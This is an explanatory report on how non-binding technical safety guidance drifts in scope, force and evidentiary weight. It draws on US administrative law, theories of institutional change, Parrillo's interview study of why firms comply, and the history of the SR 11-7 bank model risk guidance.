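# Why Technical Safety Guidance Drifts from Its Original Purpose

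## What safety guidance is for and how its use can change

Technical safety guidance is published advice on how to manage a particular technical risk, such as an error in the model a bank uses to predict loan losses or a fault in the software of a heart monitor. A public authority or a body of experts writes it, and it is not legally binding by itself. Many such documents remain in use after the problem that prompted them has passed. Years later, people apply them to machines their writers did not have in mind, treat their advice as an order, or present compliance with them as proof of something they never measured. There are examples in banking, medical devices and software security. The developers of the most capable AI models now publish safety documents called frontier safety frameworks, and the older cases may show how the use of these frameworks will change.

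In this report, *drift* means a lasting gap between a document's intended purpose and how others use it. How the gap develops depends on what kind of document guidance is and who uses it.

### Laws, rules, guidance, standards and criteria

American terms are useful here because the best-known cases are American. A law, in the narrow sense, is a statute passed by Congress. Congress seldom settles technical details itself. It delegates that power to an agency, which can then make rules with the force of law, called legislative rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes what making such a rule involves. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, the agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone affected can then immediately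 challenge the rule in court.

Guidance avoids most of this. Legally, it is either an interpretive rule, which gives an agency's reading of a statute or regulation, or a general statement of policy, which announces how the agency means to use its discretion. In practice, the label covers compliance guides, clarifications of technical detail, letters to a single firm and even training material for agency staff. EPA's *Definitions of Guidance Documents* reproduces the White House budget office's definition, which includes policy on a "technical issue" as well as on statutory and regulatory issues, so advice on how to test software also counts as guidance.

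The Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* gives the standard view that guidance does not legally bind the public. It also points out that the word "rule" can mislead, because the Administrative Procedure Act defines it broadly enough to include guidance, even though guidance is not a legislative rule. The Congressional Research Service reports that lawyers widely agree that policy statements do not bind, but agree less about interpretive rules.

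Committees of engineers and other specialists write technical standards, usually within a standards organisation. A standard specifies how to build, measure or test something precisely enough that two laboratories should get the same result. It gains legal force only when a contract requires it or when a legislature or agency writes it into a rule. A private audit criterion is narrower. It is a statement that a paid auditor checks a firm against, such as that the firm closes the computer accounts of staff who leave. A professional body or an industry group typically writes the criteria, and their force is commercial. For example, shops that take payment cards must meet the card industry's security requirements because their contracts say so.

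These differences are in who wrote the text and how binding it is. The wording itself may be identical, which is a large part of the problem. An engineering committee's recommended test can appear unchanged in an agency's guidance, then on an auditor's checklist, then in a plaintiff's complaint.

### Why an agency would rather advise

One reason agencies use guidance is that they can issue it faster than a binding rule, with fewer staff and less public involvement. They can withdraw it just as easily. In August 2026, for example, seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer special credit programmes to underserved communities (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Speed is especially important for technical risks, because a rule that takes years to make may describe equipment that nobody uses any more.

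Guidance also lets the staff who understand a hazard write directly for the engineers who must deal with it. In a 2021 memorandum defending the use of guidance, the Department of Justice described it as often clearer and more accessible than the underlying statutes and regulations. Guidance leaves room for judgement too. An agency unsure of the best method can describe a good one without forbidding better ones, and a small firm need not copy a large firm's controls.

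Some critics of these conveniences argue that agencies use guidance to change the law in practice without following the formal procedure for changing it, as the Congressional Research Service noted in an earlier report on policy statements. This is now the official US position on the worst cases. According to the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), guidance is unlawful when it skips rulemaking yet purports to directly affect private parties' rights and obligations, or when it otherwise substitutes for a rule. Defenders respond that their own empirical research shows agencies do not use guidance to escape scrutiny.

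Guidance is easy to stretch beyond its original purpose because its scope can be left unclear. Before a binding rule takes effect, an agency has to propose a text, hear objections to its scope and settle where it applies. The agency can issue guidance without fully defining its scope, expecting people to apply it sensibly, which leaves the unclear cases to the judgement of whoever uses it.

### Examiners, auditors and litigants

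Three groups account for most of the change in how guidance is used. One is examiners, the government officials who inspect regulated firms, often year after year, and can record criticisms that the firms must answer. Examiners naturally inspect against guidance because it is more specific than the statute, but this also draws their attention to whatever is easiest to see in a file. Two American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, have adopted new standards for supervisory criticism. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the standards are meant to shift examiners' focus from process and documentation to material financial risks. The regulators probably made this change because they thought examiners had been focusing too much on paperwork.

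Auditors are usually private, and the firm being audited usually pays them. They report on whether the firm meets stated criteria, so the criteria must be specific enough to pass or fail. "Review access every 90 days" is much easier to audit than "review access regularly, in proportion to the risk." Auditors working from guidance therefore have an ongoing reason to turn flexible advice into fixed requirements.

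Litigants, the parties to a lawsuit, use guidance as evidence. A plaintiff may cite it to show the standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable firm, and a defendant may cite the same document to show that it took that much care. Guidance also figures in cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who billed it dishonestly. Its weight in those cases has changed with the party in power. The Department of Justice restricted its own lawyers' reliance on guidance in 2017 and 2018, lifted the restrictions in 2021 and revived their substance in February 2025. In *DOJ's Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, Burba and Mathur (2025) think that this last change and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may together significantly affect how the department litigates such cases. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice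 of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. So a firm that followed guidance in 2022 could not have known how much weight that guidance would carry in court three years later.

### Scope, force and evidence

*Scope drift* occurs when people apply a document to systems or risks it was not written for. The Sherman Antitrust Act is a clear example because its legal force was never in doubt and only its reach changed. Congress passed the Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) describes how corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade, and used the Act against labour.

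*Force drift* occurs when advice comes to work as a requirement. The Congressional Research Service describes two Environmental Protection Agency documents that show the difference between advice and a requirement. In one, the agency instructed its staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review it because state authorities could ignore the advice, the agency could not bring an enforcement action based on it, and its text disclaimed any binding effect throughout. The other document, on monitoring air pollution, also carried a disclaimer. But it required state authorities to find gaps in existing monitoring rules and fill them through the terms of permits, which companies needed to operate. The court treated that guidance as having legal consequences and agreed to review it. Both documents had disclaimers, so the decisions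 turned on their practical effect on states and companies. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, called this inquiry "quite difficult and confused" in 2014.

Force drift can occur without the agency intending it or anyone acting in bad faith. Firms may feel pressure to follow advice even when the officials who wrote it sincerely regard it as optional.

*Evidence drift* is a change in what compliance is taken to prove. ISO 9001, a widely used international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality, including how it documents its processes, handles complaints and corrects mistakes. It includes no product tests. A supplier that uses its ISO 9001 certificate to persuade a buyer that its valves will not leak is presenting valid evidence about its quality management as if it were evidence about the valves. The certificate may still be useful to the buyer, since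 well-run factories probably make fewer bad valves.

The three often occur together. Once an auditor treats advice as a requirement, a pass becomes something to display, and a customer may read the pass as a general assurance of safety.

### What political scientists mean by drift

Scholars of institutions used the term "drift" first, and they use it more narrowly. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) set out to explain why American social programmes protected people less completely than before, although most had survived attempts to cut them. Part of his answer was drift, by which he means a change in a policy's effect without any significant change in its structure, typically because its circumstances have changed.

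Hacker's main example is a 1974 pensions statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Most plans then ran through outside insurers, which pooled risks across many firms, so the exemption looked minor. Corporations rushed to set up exempt plans to escape regulation. After that they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. The wording stayed the same while a growing share of American health insurance became exempt from state regulation. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen use a simpler example, the federal minimum wage. Congress does not index it to prices, so anyone who wants its real value to fall only has to block an update.

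*Conversion*, a term Hacker takes from Kathleen Thelen, means redirecting an existing institution to new purposes. The Sherman Act's use against unions is a standard example. *Layering*, which comes from Eric Schickler, means adding new arrangements on top of old ones that nobody can or will dismantle. Streeck and Thelen, in their *Introduction* to a 2005 volume on advanced economies, argued that such terms were needed because scholars tended to understate how much was changing or to dismiss the changes they did observe as minor adjustments within a stable system. Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, follow the 2005 volume in counting four types of change: drift, conversion, layering and *displacement*, the replacement of old rules by new ones. Drift and conversion both leave the text unchanged, but they define drift as neglect of the old rule in a changed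 setting and conversion as active exploitation of the rule's ambiguities.

By that test, much of what happens to technical guidance is conversion. An examiner who interprets a document on spreadsheets as covering neural networks, for example, has redeployed it. It is drift in Hacker's sense when nobody reinterprets the document but the systems it covers become more powerful each year. Force drift is nearly always conversion. Evidence drift fits the scheme worst, because the rule and its enforcement may stay the same while outsiders infer more from a passing result.

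The theorists differ on when to expect conversion. Hacker expects it where a policy is hard to change formally but leaves wide discretion to those who carry it out, because people who cannot rewrite the policy work inside it. Where formal change is easy and discretion is wide, he predicts open revision. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where opponents have little power to block change, reasoning that someone who can veto a new rule can often veto a new reading of an old one. Guidance is easy to revise and leaves wide discretion, so Hacker's scheme predicts revision and theirs predicts conversion. The stretched documents seem to favour Mahoney and Thelen, but they also fit Hacker's account if ease of revision depends on who wants the change. The agency can easily revise its own document, while an auditor or a plaintiff cannot reissue it and can only read it in a new way.

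The terms drift, conversion and layering often describe episodes of change without explaining why they happened, a complaint that Béland and Powell repeat. For technical documents, the most useful part of the theory is probably Mahoney and Thelen's more modest list of reasons why rules are open to change. No rule is precise enough to cover every situation, and authors cannot foresee all the settings in which others will apply their words. Rules also rest on unstated assumptions that readers may stop sharing, and the people who apply a rule often did not design it.

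### Stretching a document is not always harmful

Mahoney and Thelen illustrate that last point with a case that many people would count as a success. The 1964 Civil Rights Act created a commission on equal employment, which Congress made very weak as a political compromise. Commission officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges read the law broadly, and the weak provision grew into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Whether that was good depends on one's view of the policy, not on how far the provision's use departed from its design.

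People may likewise stretch technical guidance because it works and nothing better exists. An inspector who meets a new kind of system that no rule covers can borrow the nearest sound advice or go without, and borrowing will often be safer. It can also be useful to treat guidance as firm. Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to ensure that its employees do not depart from the agency's guidance "without appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence", which deliberately makes the guidance harder to set aside so that companies can rely on it. The harm has to be shown case by case. Examples include money spent on controls that reduce no risk, a hazard that everyone overlooked because a certificate seemed to cover it, and a better method that firms avoided because the document described a different one.

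Five questions bring this out, and they apply equally to a bank circular and to an AI developer's safety framework.

1. What did the authors write it for? Without an answer there is no gap to measure, and the stated purpose may be vaguer than later critics remember.
2. Who stretched it? An examiner, an auditor and a litigant want different things from the same page, and sometimes the authors do the stretching.
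3. What in the text allowed this? A broad definition, a number that is easy to check or a missing statement of limits can each be enough.
4. What followed, in costs and in gains? The fair comparison is with what people would have used instead, which may have been nothing.
5. How did the authors respond? They can revise the document, withdraw it, layer clarifications on top or leave it alone. Silence is also a response, since drift in Hacker's sense needs only that nobody updates the text.

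## Why firms obey guidance that does not bind them

Firms do not break the law by ignoring guidance, yet many treat it as law. The fullest evidence on why comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale. The article grew out of a 2017 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight fields of regulation, including drugs, pollution, workplace safety, aviation and banking. About half worked in industry, a quarter in agencies and a fifth in unions or advocacy groups.

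Parrillo found these people by asking well-connected contacts at the Conference who knew about guidance from experience. He interviewed the people they suggested and asked them for more names. He followed the referrals furthest for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so nearly half of the interviewees were experts on one of those two agencies. The interviews had no fixed questions, which let people raise causes that Parrillo might not have thought to ask about.

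A study like this can show how pressure works but not how common it is. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, accepted that limit but found it convincing when several people with decades of experience call a practice widespread. The method probably also under-represents small firms that have never dealt with an agency, because referrals that start with well-connected people in Washington are unlikely to reach them.

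In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), Parrillo told a congressional committee that most firms in most industries probably welcome guidance most of the time, because otherwise they would learn what the agency expects only after spending the money. This does not explain why firms follow guidance they disagree with. Parrillo identifies four sources of pressure to do so.

### Approval, trust and compliance staff

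One reason firms follow guidance that does not bind them is that they need an agency's approval to sell a product or collect a payment. The pressure to comply can then be overwhelming. It grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty of getting it, the cost of reapplying after a refusal and the agency's freedom to delay. A former senior EPA official showed how much delay matters by comparing two kinds of approval under the Clean Air Act. Automakers cannot ship a new model until EPA certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two can let a competitor get ahead, so they do what the certifying office says. A paper mill must renew its permit every five years, but the old permit stays in force while EPA considers the application, so the mill can keep operating while it argues with the agency.

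The pressure to follow guidance can also disappear once a firm has its approval. Pesticide makers run their safety studies the way EPA's guidance recommends because studies done differently may delay an application or cause it to fail. Most registrations are then permanent unless EPA cancels them through a lengthy proceeding. An EPA official said that if the agency asks for more at that stage, the manufacturer can decline.

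Firms also feel pressure to follow guidance because they have a continuing relationship with the regulator. Some regulation is so complicated that any large firm will eventually break a rule, and following guidance helps build the trust that leads an agency to treat the violation as an honest mistake. The environmental counsel of a Fortune 100 company called a good relationship with EPA an "investment" that the company might later need to "cash in". This pressure is especially clear at banks, which examiners visit regularly.

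Parrillo cites a study of environmental permits in six states in the 1990s that gives some statistical support for this. It found that companies with fewer recorded violations got their permits faster. But the study measured violations of law, not departures from guidance, so it supports only the general idea that a good record helps a company with regulators. Firms' beliefs may matter as much as agencies' actual conduct. Several people who deal with the FDA told Parrillo that companies exaggerate the risk of retaliation, but a company that fears it will follow the guidance anyway.

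The third source is inside the firm. In 1991 new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged companies to set up compliance programmes, and large firms have since hired compliance officers by the hundred. Many are not lawyers. Their job is to find out what the agency wants and get their colleagues to do it, and it makes little difference to that job whether the agency states its wishes in a rule or in guidance. One healthcare lawyer who lectured to a group of compliance officers found them surprised that anyone would question whether an agency had followed the right procedure in adopting a policy. Small firms can pick up the same habits from contractors. Doctors' practices, for example, often pay specialist companies to bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and those companies follow its guidance closely. The evidence for this source is thinner than for the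 others because firms differ in who makes these decisions and publish little about it.

### The arithmetic of enforcement

A firm may feel none of these pressures and still worry about a penalty. Parrillo describes the calculation in words, and it can be written as an inequality. A firm has reason to follow guidance when:

cost of following < P(detection) × [cost of the proceeding + P(violation found) × sanction]

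P(detection) is the probability that the agency notices the departure and starts a proceeding. Departing from guidance is not in itself an offence, so P(violation found) is the probability that the proceeding ends with a finding that the firm broke the underlying statute or rule.

Suppose, with invented figures, that following the guidance would cost a firm $2 million. If the firm ignores it, there is a 90% chance of detection, which would lead to a proceeding. The proceeding would cost the firm $3 million whatever the outcome, and there is a 20% chance that it would end in a $10 million sanction. The expected cost of ignoring the guidance is then 0.9 × ($3m + 0.2 × $10m) = $4.5 million, so the firm complies even though it would probably win the case. It would comply even if it were certain to win, because the proceeding alone has an expected cost of 0.9 × $3m = $2.7 million. If the chance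 of detection were 1%, the expected cost of ignoring the guidance would fall from $4.5 million to $50,000, and the firm would have little reason to comply.

A proceeding burdens a firm with more than lawyers' fees. Adam Kushner, a former director of civil enforcement at EPA, said that firms settled mainly because a case distracted important staff from running the business. Bad publicity can also be expensive, depending on who was harmed. Studies of share prices find that when a company has cheated its investors or customers, its value falls by much more than the expected penalties and damages, about seven times more in cases of accounting fraud. In pollution cases the fall roughly matches those costs, so publicity seems to add little.

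The inequality simplifies in two ways. It assumes that following guidance removes the risk of enforcement, which is nearly true in some fields. The Fortune 100 counsel estimated that following EPA guidance protected a company 98% of the time. It also assumes that a firm cares only about average losses, which is false when a sanction could close the firm. The health department's inspector general can exclude a hospital or supplier from Medicare, and in recent years had excluded three to four thousand people and firms a year. Few providers would accept even a small chance of exclusion. Fines on large companies are often too small a share of revenue to have a comparable effect.

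Only four interviewees cited the chance that judges would defer to an agency's guidance as a reason to follow it, probably because few disputes reach a judge. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision may therefore change everyday compliance less than it changes litigation.

### Where firms ignore guidance

If these pressures explain why firms comply, guidance should have less effect where the pressures are weak. Parrillo found four such areas, and they fit the explanation. They are not an independent test of it, though, because the explanation and the examples came from the same interviews.

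The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no power to approve anything in advance. It has so few inspectors that, by interviewees' estimates, the average workplace goes 70 to 140 years between inspections, and its fines were often only $3,000 to $5,000. Companies with fewer than 500 employees rarely had a full-time safety specialist. John Newquist, who worked at OSHA for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Others said nobody really knew how much companies followed it. By contrast, the mine safety agency inspected each mine four times a year, and mine operators received guidance as a normal part of business.

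Large companies paid more attention to OSHA's guidance, but their safety staff sometimes knew more than the agency and were willing to question it. This suggests that specialist staff make a firm more likely to follow guidance only if they think the agency knows better than they do.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers mainly by bringing individual cases. According to David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, the agency sued about 25 dishonest debt-settlement companies, but many others carried on because it had to prove each case separately. A binding rule made the cases quick to win, which guidance would not have done, and the companies abandoned their schemes.

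At the time of the study, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined all of the roughly 150 large banks it oversaw. It also oversaw more than 15,000 other companies, such as payday lenders and debt collectors, many of which it did not examine. A former senior official there said that the banks usually acted on its guidance, while the other companies were more reluctant to change how they did business and often hoped the agency would never find them.

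Water pollution regulation offers the most informative comparison, because the same guidance applied with and without prior approval. EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers had issued guidance on which land contains federally protected waters. A landowner could ask the Corps for a decision before building, or build without asking and risk a lawsuit from EPA. A lawyer at an environmental group thought guidance might have much the same effect as a binding rule on owners who asked, but much less effect on those who did not, because EPA had to build each case against them from scratch. This is one lawyer's account, and owners who avoid asking are probably less cautious to begin with. But the wording of the guidance cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups.

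### Why officials rarely make exceptions

Firms would feel less pressure to follow guidance if they could easily get permission to depart from it. Agencies can give that permission, but officials often refuse, even when they think the firm has a good case. A former senior EPA official said that officials might tell a company, "You're right, but there's nothing I can do for you."

One reason is that other people demand consistency from the agency. A firm's competitors object if it gets special treatment, and so may advocacy groups, journalists and members of Congress. Some competitors will also ask for the same exception, which takes more staff time and can leave the guidance meaningless. Kushner recalled telling companies that even if they thought EPA's penalty policy was arbitrary, at least it was equally arbitrary for everyone, and he said industry accepted this.

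An agency could avoid much of the unfairness by publishing its reasons for each exception and applying them to similar cases, which Parrillo calls "principled flexibility". But the firm first has to make its case, and then someone has to investigate the request. An official at the airlines' trade association gave the example of aviation circulars, which officially describe one way of complying with a rule but allow others. An airline that wants to use another way must in effect redo the government's research and testing, so the circular's way often becomes the only one in practice.

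A heavy workload makes exceptions even less likely. The Army Corps made about 45,000 decisions a year on whether land contained protected waters. Its field staff used a checklist based on guidance from the Bush administration, and the checklist made any departure from that guidance easy to spot. When the Obama administration issued draft guidance that took a different approach, field staff carried on as before, according to an official at an environmental group.

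Appealing to a more senior official seldom helps. Managers depend on their staff and do not want to embarrass them, and they usually have less time and technical knowledge than the person who refused the request. Firms also hesitate to go over the head of someone they will have to deal with again. Many officials are scientists or engineers, who are less familiar than lawyers with the idea of a policy that they should follow unless someone gives a good reason not to.

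Guidance that does not bind firms may still bind an agency's junior staff. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022) examined OSHA, the federal immigration service and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Officials at all three believed that guidance had to be able to bind frontline staff, since otherwise similar cases would get different results. The agency's leaders remain free to make exceptions, but firms mostly deal with staff who don't have that freedom.

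### Structure or bad faith

In an influential 1992 article, the legal scholar Robert Anthony argued that agencies often meant to coerce firms through guidance while pretending it was optional. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (Zinberg 2024), written for a group that campaigns against regulation, makes a similar charge.

Parrillo agrees that firms often have no practical choice about following guidance, but thinks officials' bad faith is seldom the reason. Congress decides whether a firm needs approval and how heavy the penalties are. The official who writes the guidance can change neither, so firms would face the same pressure whatever that official intended. Most senior officials presumably know that firms will feel this pressure, but if knowing it made guidance improper, many agencies could hardly issue any.

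This does not fully answer the critics. An official who wants a new policy may choose guidance over a binding rule because guidance is easier to issue and firms will follow it anyway. Parrillo acknowledges this, but replies that the objection is really about which policies are important enough to need a formal rule. He also found that some officials refused exceptions because they were sure the guidance was right, which he considers the least defensible reason. A former agency general counsel described career staff who tried to commit their superiors to the staff's preferred policy by getting them to sign guidance.

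It is hard to judge from these interviews how rare such cases are. By Parrillo's figures, 93 of the 135 interviewees were current or former agency officials. They may have described official motives generously, although many had since moved to industry or advocacy groups. His structural explanation does not depend on their honesty about motives, because paper mills can argue with EPA more freely than automakers can, whatever its officials intend.

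### Interpretive rules and missing numbers

Parrillo's study left open whether its findings apply to all guidance. Because the status of interpretive rules is disputed, he covered them only where the interviewee considered them non-binding. Ronald Levin, in *The Binding Effect of Interpretive Rules*, praised the study but thought this gap needed further work. Levin and Blake Emerson then interviewed officials at several agencies for the Conference. Many agency lawyers treated all guidance as a single category, and no official claimed that an interpretive rule could not be challenged within the agency. Levin concluded that Parrillo's findings probably hold for interpretive rules as well as policy statements.

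Quantitative evidence is still scarce. *Policies that Bind* (Haeder and Yackee, 2020) used survey results on 41 FDA policies, 20 made through notice and comment and 21 through guidance, and concluded that the subject clearly needed more quantitative research. One obstacle, which *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance* (Yackee, 2021) points out, is that nobody knows how many guidance documents agencies issue each year. Without that number, researchers cannot calculate the share that firms treat as binding.

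Yackee also describes a case that Parrillo's four pressures do not explain. In February 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published non-binding advice on how to reopen schools safely during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to media reports, some state and local officials and teachers' unions planned to treat the advice as a binding standard, which could have kept schools closed if they could not meet the standard. The pressure on schools came from these officials and unions, not from the agency that wrote the advice.

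## Bank model risk guidance, 2011 to 2026

The history of one guidance document shows the pressure that regular examinations put on banks. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its number among the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation letters. Over the next decade examiners and banks applied it to money-laundering alerts and sanctions lists as well as to loans and investments. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a much narrower text.

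### What the agencies asked for in 2011

Banks were using more models by 2011, partly because regulators had changed the rules on how much capital they must hold against losses, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* puts more weight on the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how far investments would lose value together in a crash, without enough independent challenge of the results.

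The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as any quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. The guidance listed many possible uses, from valuing investments to "informing business decisions" and "measuring compliance with internal limits".

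Banks were to validate their models, including those bought from outside suppliers. For a model that predicts mortgage defaults, this meant checking that the design and data made sense, monitoring whether the model still suited current conditions, and comparing its predictions with actual defaults. Banks were generally to give this work to people who had not built the model and had no stake in the result. They also had to review each model at least once a year to see whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough.

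The agencies called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who is paid to approve models has the wrong incentives, and a validator the trading desk can ignore has no influence. The agencies also expected banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired.

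The agencies understood that even a good model can do harm when misused, and they named misuse as one of the two main causes of model risk. They asked banks to verify that any extension of a model "beyond its original scope is valid", but there was no equivalent check on extending the guidance itself.

The 2011 text also sounded more like an order than later versions did. Its cover letter ended by saying that all banks "should ensure" their policies were consistent with the guidance's principles and "supervisory expectations". According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the guidance never acknowledged that it was unenforceable.

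### How the guidance reached other systems

The 2011 definition was not limited to any line of business, so it could apply wherever a bank worked with numbers. The most disputed case was money laundering. Banks must run a programme to detect and report suspicious activity under the Bank Secrecy Act, and they must avoid dealing with anyone on the sanctions lists of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. They use software for both jobs. Some of it estimates how risky a customer is, which fits the definition well, but some only compares a name with a list or adds up a day's cash deposits.

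Even software that does make estimates is hard to validate the way a bank validates a loan model. A bank eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted, but it often never learns whether a transaction it reported was criminal, so it can't compare its predictions with results. It may also accept many false alarms to miss fewer crimes, and it may have to change the system quickly when criminals change their methods. Ten years after the original guidance, the agencies acknowledged these differences in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), known as SR 21-8.

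The 2011 letter formally applied "as appropriate" to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, including small ones, with allowances for size and complexity but no minimum size. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance only in 2017, and did not expect banks with less than $1 billion in assets to follow it unless their model use was significant, complex or especially risky.

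Some people came to believe that community banks had to validate every model every year. The OCC corrected them in 2025 with Bulletin 2025-26. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) quotes the bulletin's statement that the guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation by community banks. According to the summary *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, examiners would also not criticise a community bank solely for how often it validated its models, if the frequency suited its risks.

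The mistake is easy to make because the 2011 letter called for a yearly *review* of each model, which included deciding whether more validation was needed. That difference is easily lost in a summary. Even Sullivan & Cromwell, whose lawyers specialise in bank regulation, wrote that the guidance "required" banks to "review or validate" each model at least annually.

The 2011 guidance covered machine learning without any such misreading. A neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default was always a model under the 2011 definition, because it turns data into a quantitative estimate, as an old-fashioned credit score does. This is close to drift in Hacker's sense. In March 2021 the Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) asked for comments on how financial institutions used AI, how they controlled its risks and what difficulties they faced. (The NCUA supervises credit unions.)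 Bankers still wanted answers in October 2025, when the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to clarify how model risk guidance applied to AI and to close "AI knowledge gaps" among the agencies' own staff.

### The bankers' letter of June 2021

In SR 21-8, the agencies tried to fix the money-laundering problem without rewriting the guidance. They stated that the guidance was nonbinding and not a set of testing procedures. Each bank could decide for itself whether a system was a model, and could make less important changes without revalidating the whole system. This was layering, since the 2011 text stayed in place. The agencies had told banks to examine any extension of a model beyond its original use. They were now, in effect, doing the same for their own guidance, after banks and examiners had spent years extending it.

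The agencies asked for comments, and the American Bankers Association replied on 11 June. Its letter, by Rowe and Strand (2021), is the most detailed public account of how the guidance worked in practice. They complained mainly that most systems for money-laundering and sanctions compliance were "considered models by default". Examiners and banks did this because the systems were important, without asking whether they fitted the definition of a model. Rowe and Strand wrote that after a decade the habit had become ingrained.

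One banker described a system that monitored transactions using about 60 rules. The bank treated the rules collectively as one model, but examiners expected it to validate each rule to make sure it raised alerts properly. Rowe and Strand called this extensive and time-consuming work that "may not be warranted". The examiners had a good reason to want each rule checked, because one broken rule can leave a crime undetected, and any competent software team would test each one. But testing that a rule works as written takes much less work than fully validating its theory, data and performance, and the letter does not make clear which the examiners wanted.

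Other bankers described delays. A bank may need to update the list in its sanctions screening system every day. If the system counts as a model, each update is a change to a model, and someone has to decide whether it calls for revalidation. Several bankers said that when they were under pressure from supervisors and unsure whether a change was important enough to need validation, they deliberately delayed or dropped it. If the letter is right about this, guidance meant to reduce risk sometimes led banks to keep controls that they already wanted to improve.

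Banks found it harder to introduce new systems. Examiners often required a bank to run a new system alongside the old one, which could take six to twelve months or longer. Banks were increasingly interested in using machine learning to find suspicious activity, but full validation added delay and cost, and some boards decided that the improvement was not worth it. Even after a new program had been validated, bank staff found it difficult to explain the changes to supervisors.

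The examiners disagreed about what a model was. At one bank they decided that the program for rating customers' risk was not a model but that sanctions screening was. This is nearly the reverse of what the definition suggests, since a risk rating is an estimate and screening mostly matches names. Bankers reported conflicting interpretations between agencies, and between the model risk and money-laundering examiners of a single agency. Rowe and Strand blamed consultants' recommendations and banks' own model risk teams as well as the examiners.

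The bankers had an obvious interest in making these complaints, since their association represents firms that would save money if fewer systems counted as models. It wanted each bank's own judgement about what counts as a model to prevail unless an examiner could justify a different answer from the text. The letter relies on unnamed bankers and gives no figures for how many had each problem. The agencies also invited complaints, for instance by mentioning reports of "substantial delays" in their questions and asking for examples. One regional bank, however, said that its team validated new monitoring scenarios fast enough to cause no delay.

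Other parts of the letter make it more believable. The association could have asked for weaker guidance but did not. It said that the guidance had worked well for ten years, that model risk managers found it helpful and comprehensive, and that the principles should not change. It asked mainly for examples of what was and was not a model, and it accepted that many compliance systems were properly classified as models.

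The benefit of the extra validation is harder to establish. The bankers could not recall a case where it had found a problem or improved risk management, and one description of it was "checkers checking checkers". People who dislike a review may not remember what it found, and the letter does not report what examiners or validators thought. Even so, the Bank Secrecy Act already required independent testing of compliance programmes, and banks also audited their systems, so model validation had to find something those checks missed to be worth its cost.

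### Is a cash alert a model?

The dispute is easier to follow with a very simple system. Suppose that a bank's software flags every cash transaction above $10,000. If *x* is the amount in dollars, the rule is:

flag(*x*) = 1 if *x* > 10,000, and 0 otherwise

A rule that flags cash payments above $10,000 is probably not a model under the 2011 definition, but someone could reasonably argue that it is. The rule takes in data and processes it, comparing two numbers is arguably a mathematical technique, and the limit may reflect an assumption that large cash payments are riskier. The agencies also listed meeting regulatory reporting requirements among the uses of models, and such a rule often helps a bank do that. The best argument against calling it a model is that it doesn't estimate anything and only reports whether a payment was above the limit. Rowe and Strand made this argument about monitoring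 rules in general. A cautious bank might still have put the rule in its model inventory to avoid a possible argument with an examiner.

In 2021 the agencies discussed almost exactly this case. Their first example of a tool that "likely would not" be a model was a simple, stand-alone one that flags transactions based on a single factor, such as a report of cash transactions above a certain value. They explained that such a tool may lack one of a model's three components: an input, a processing step that produces estimates, and a report that makes the estimates useful.

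That settled the question for stand-alone tools but not for the banker's monitoring system, in which a cash limit was one of 60 rules. The agencies gave no example of a system that combined many simple rules. Calling the system a tool would not have saved the bank much work anyway, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies also wrote that prudent management of *any* automated monitoring system included periodic tests of its thresholds and independent validation of its method.

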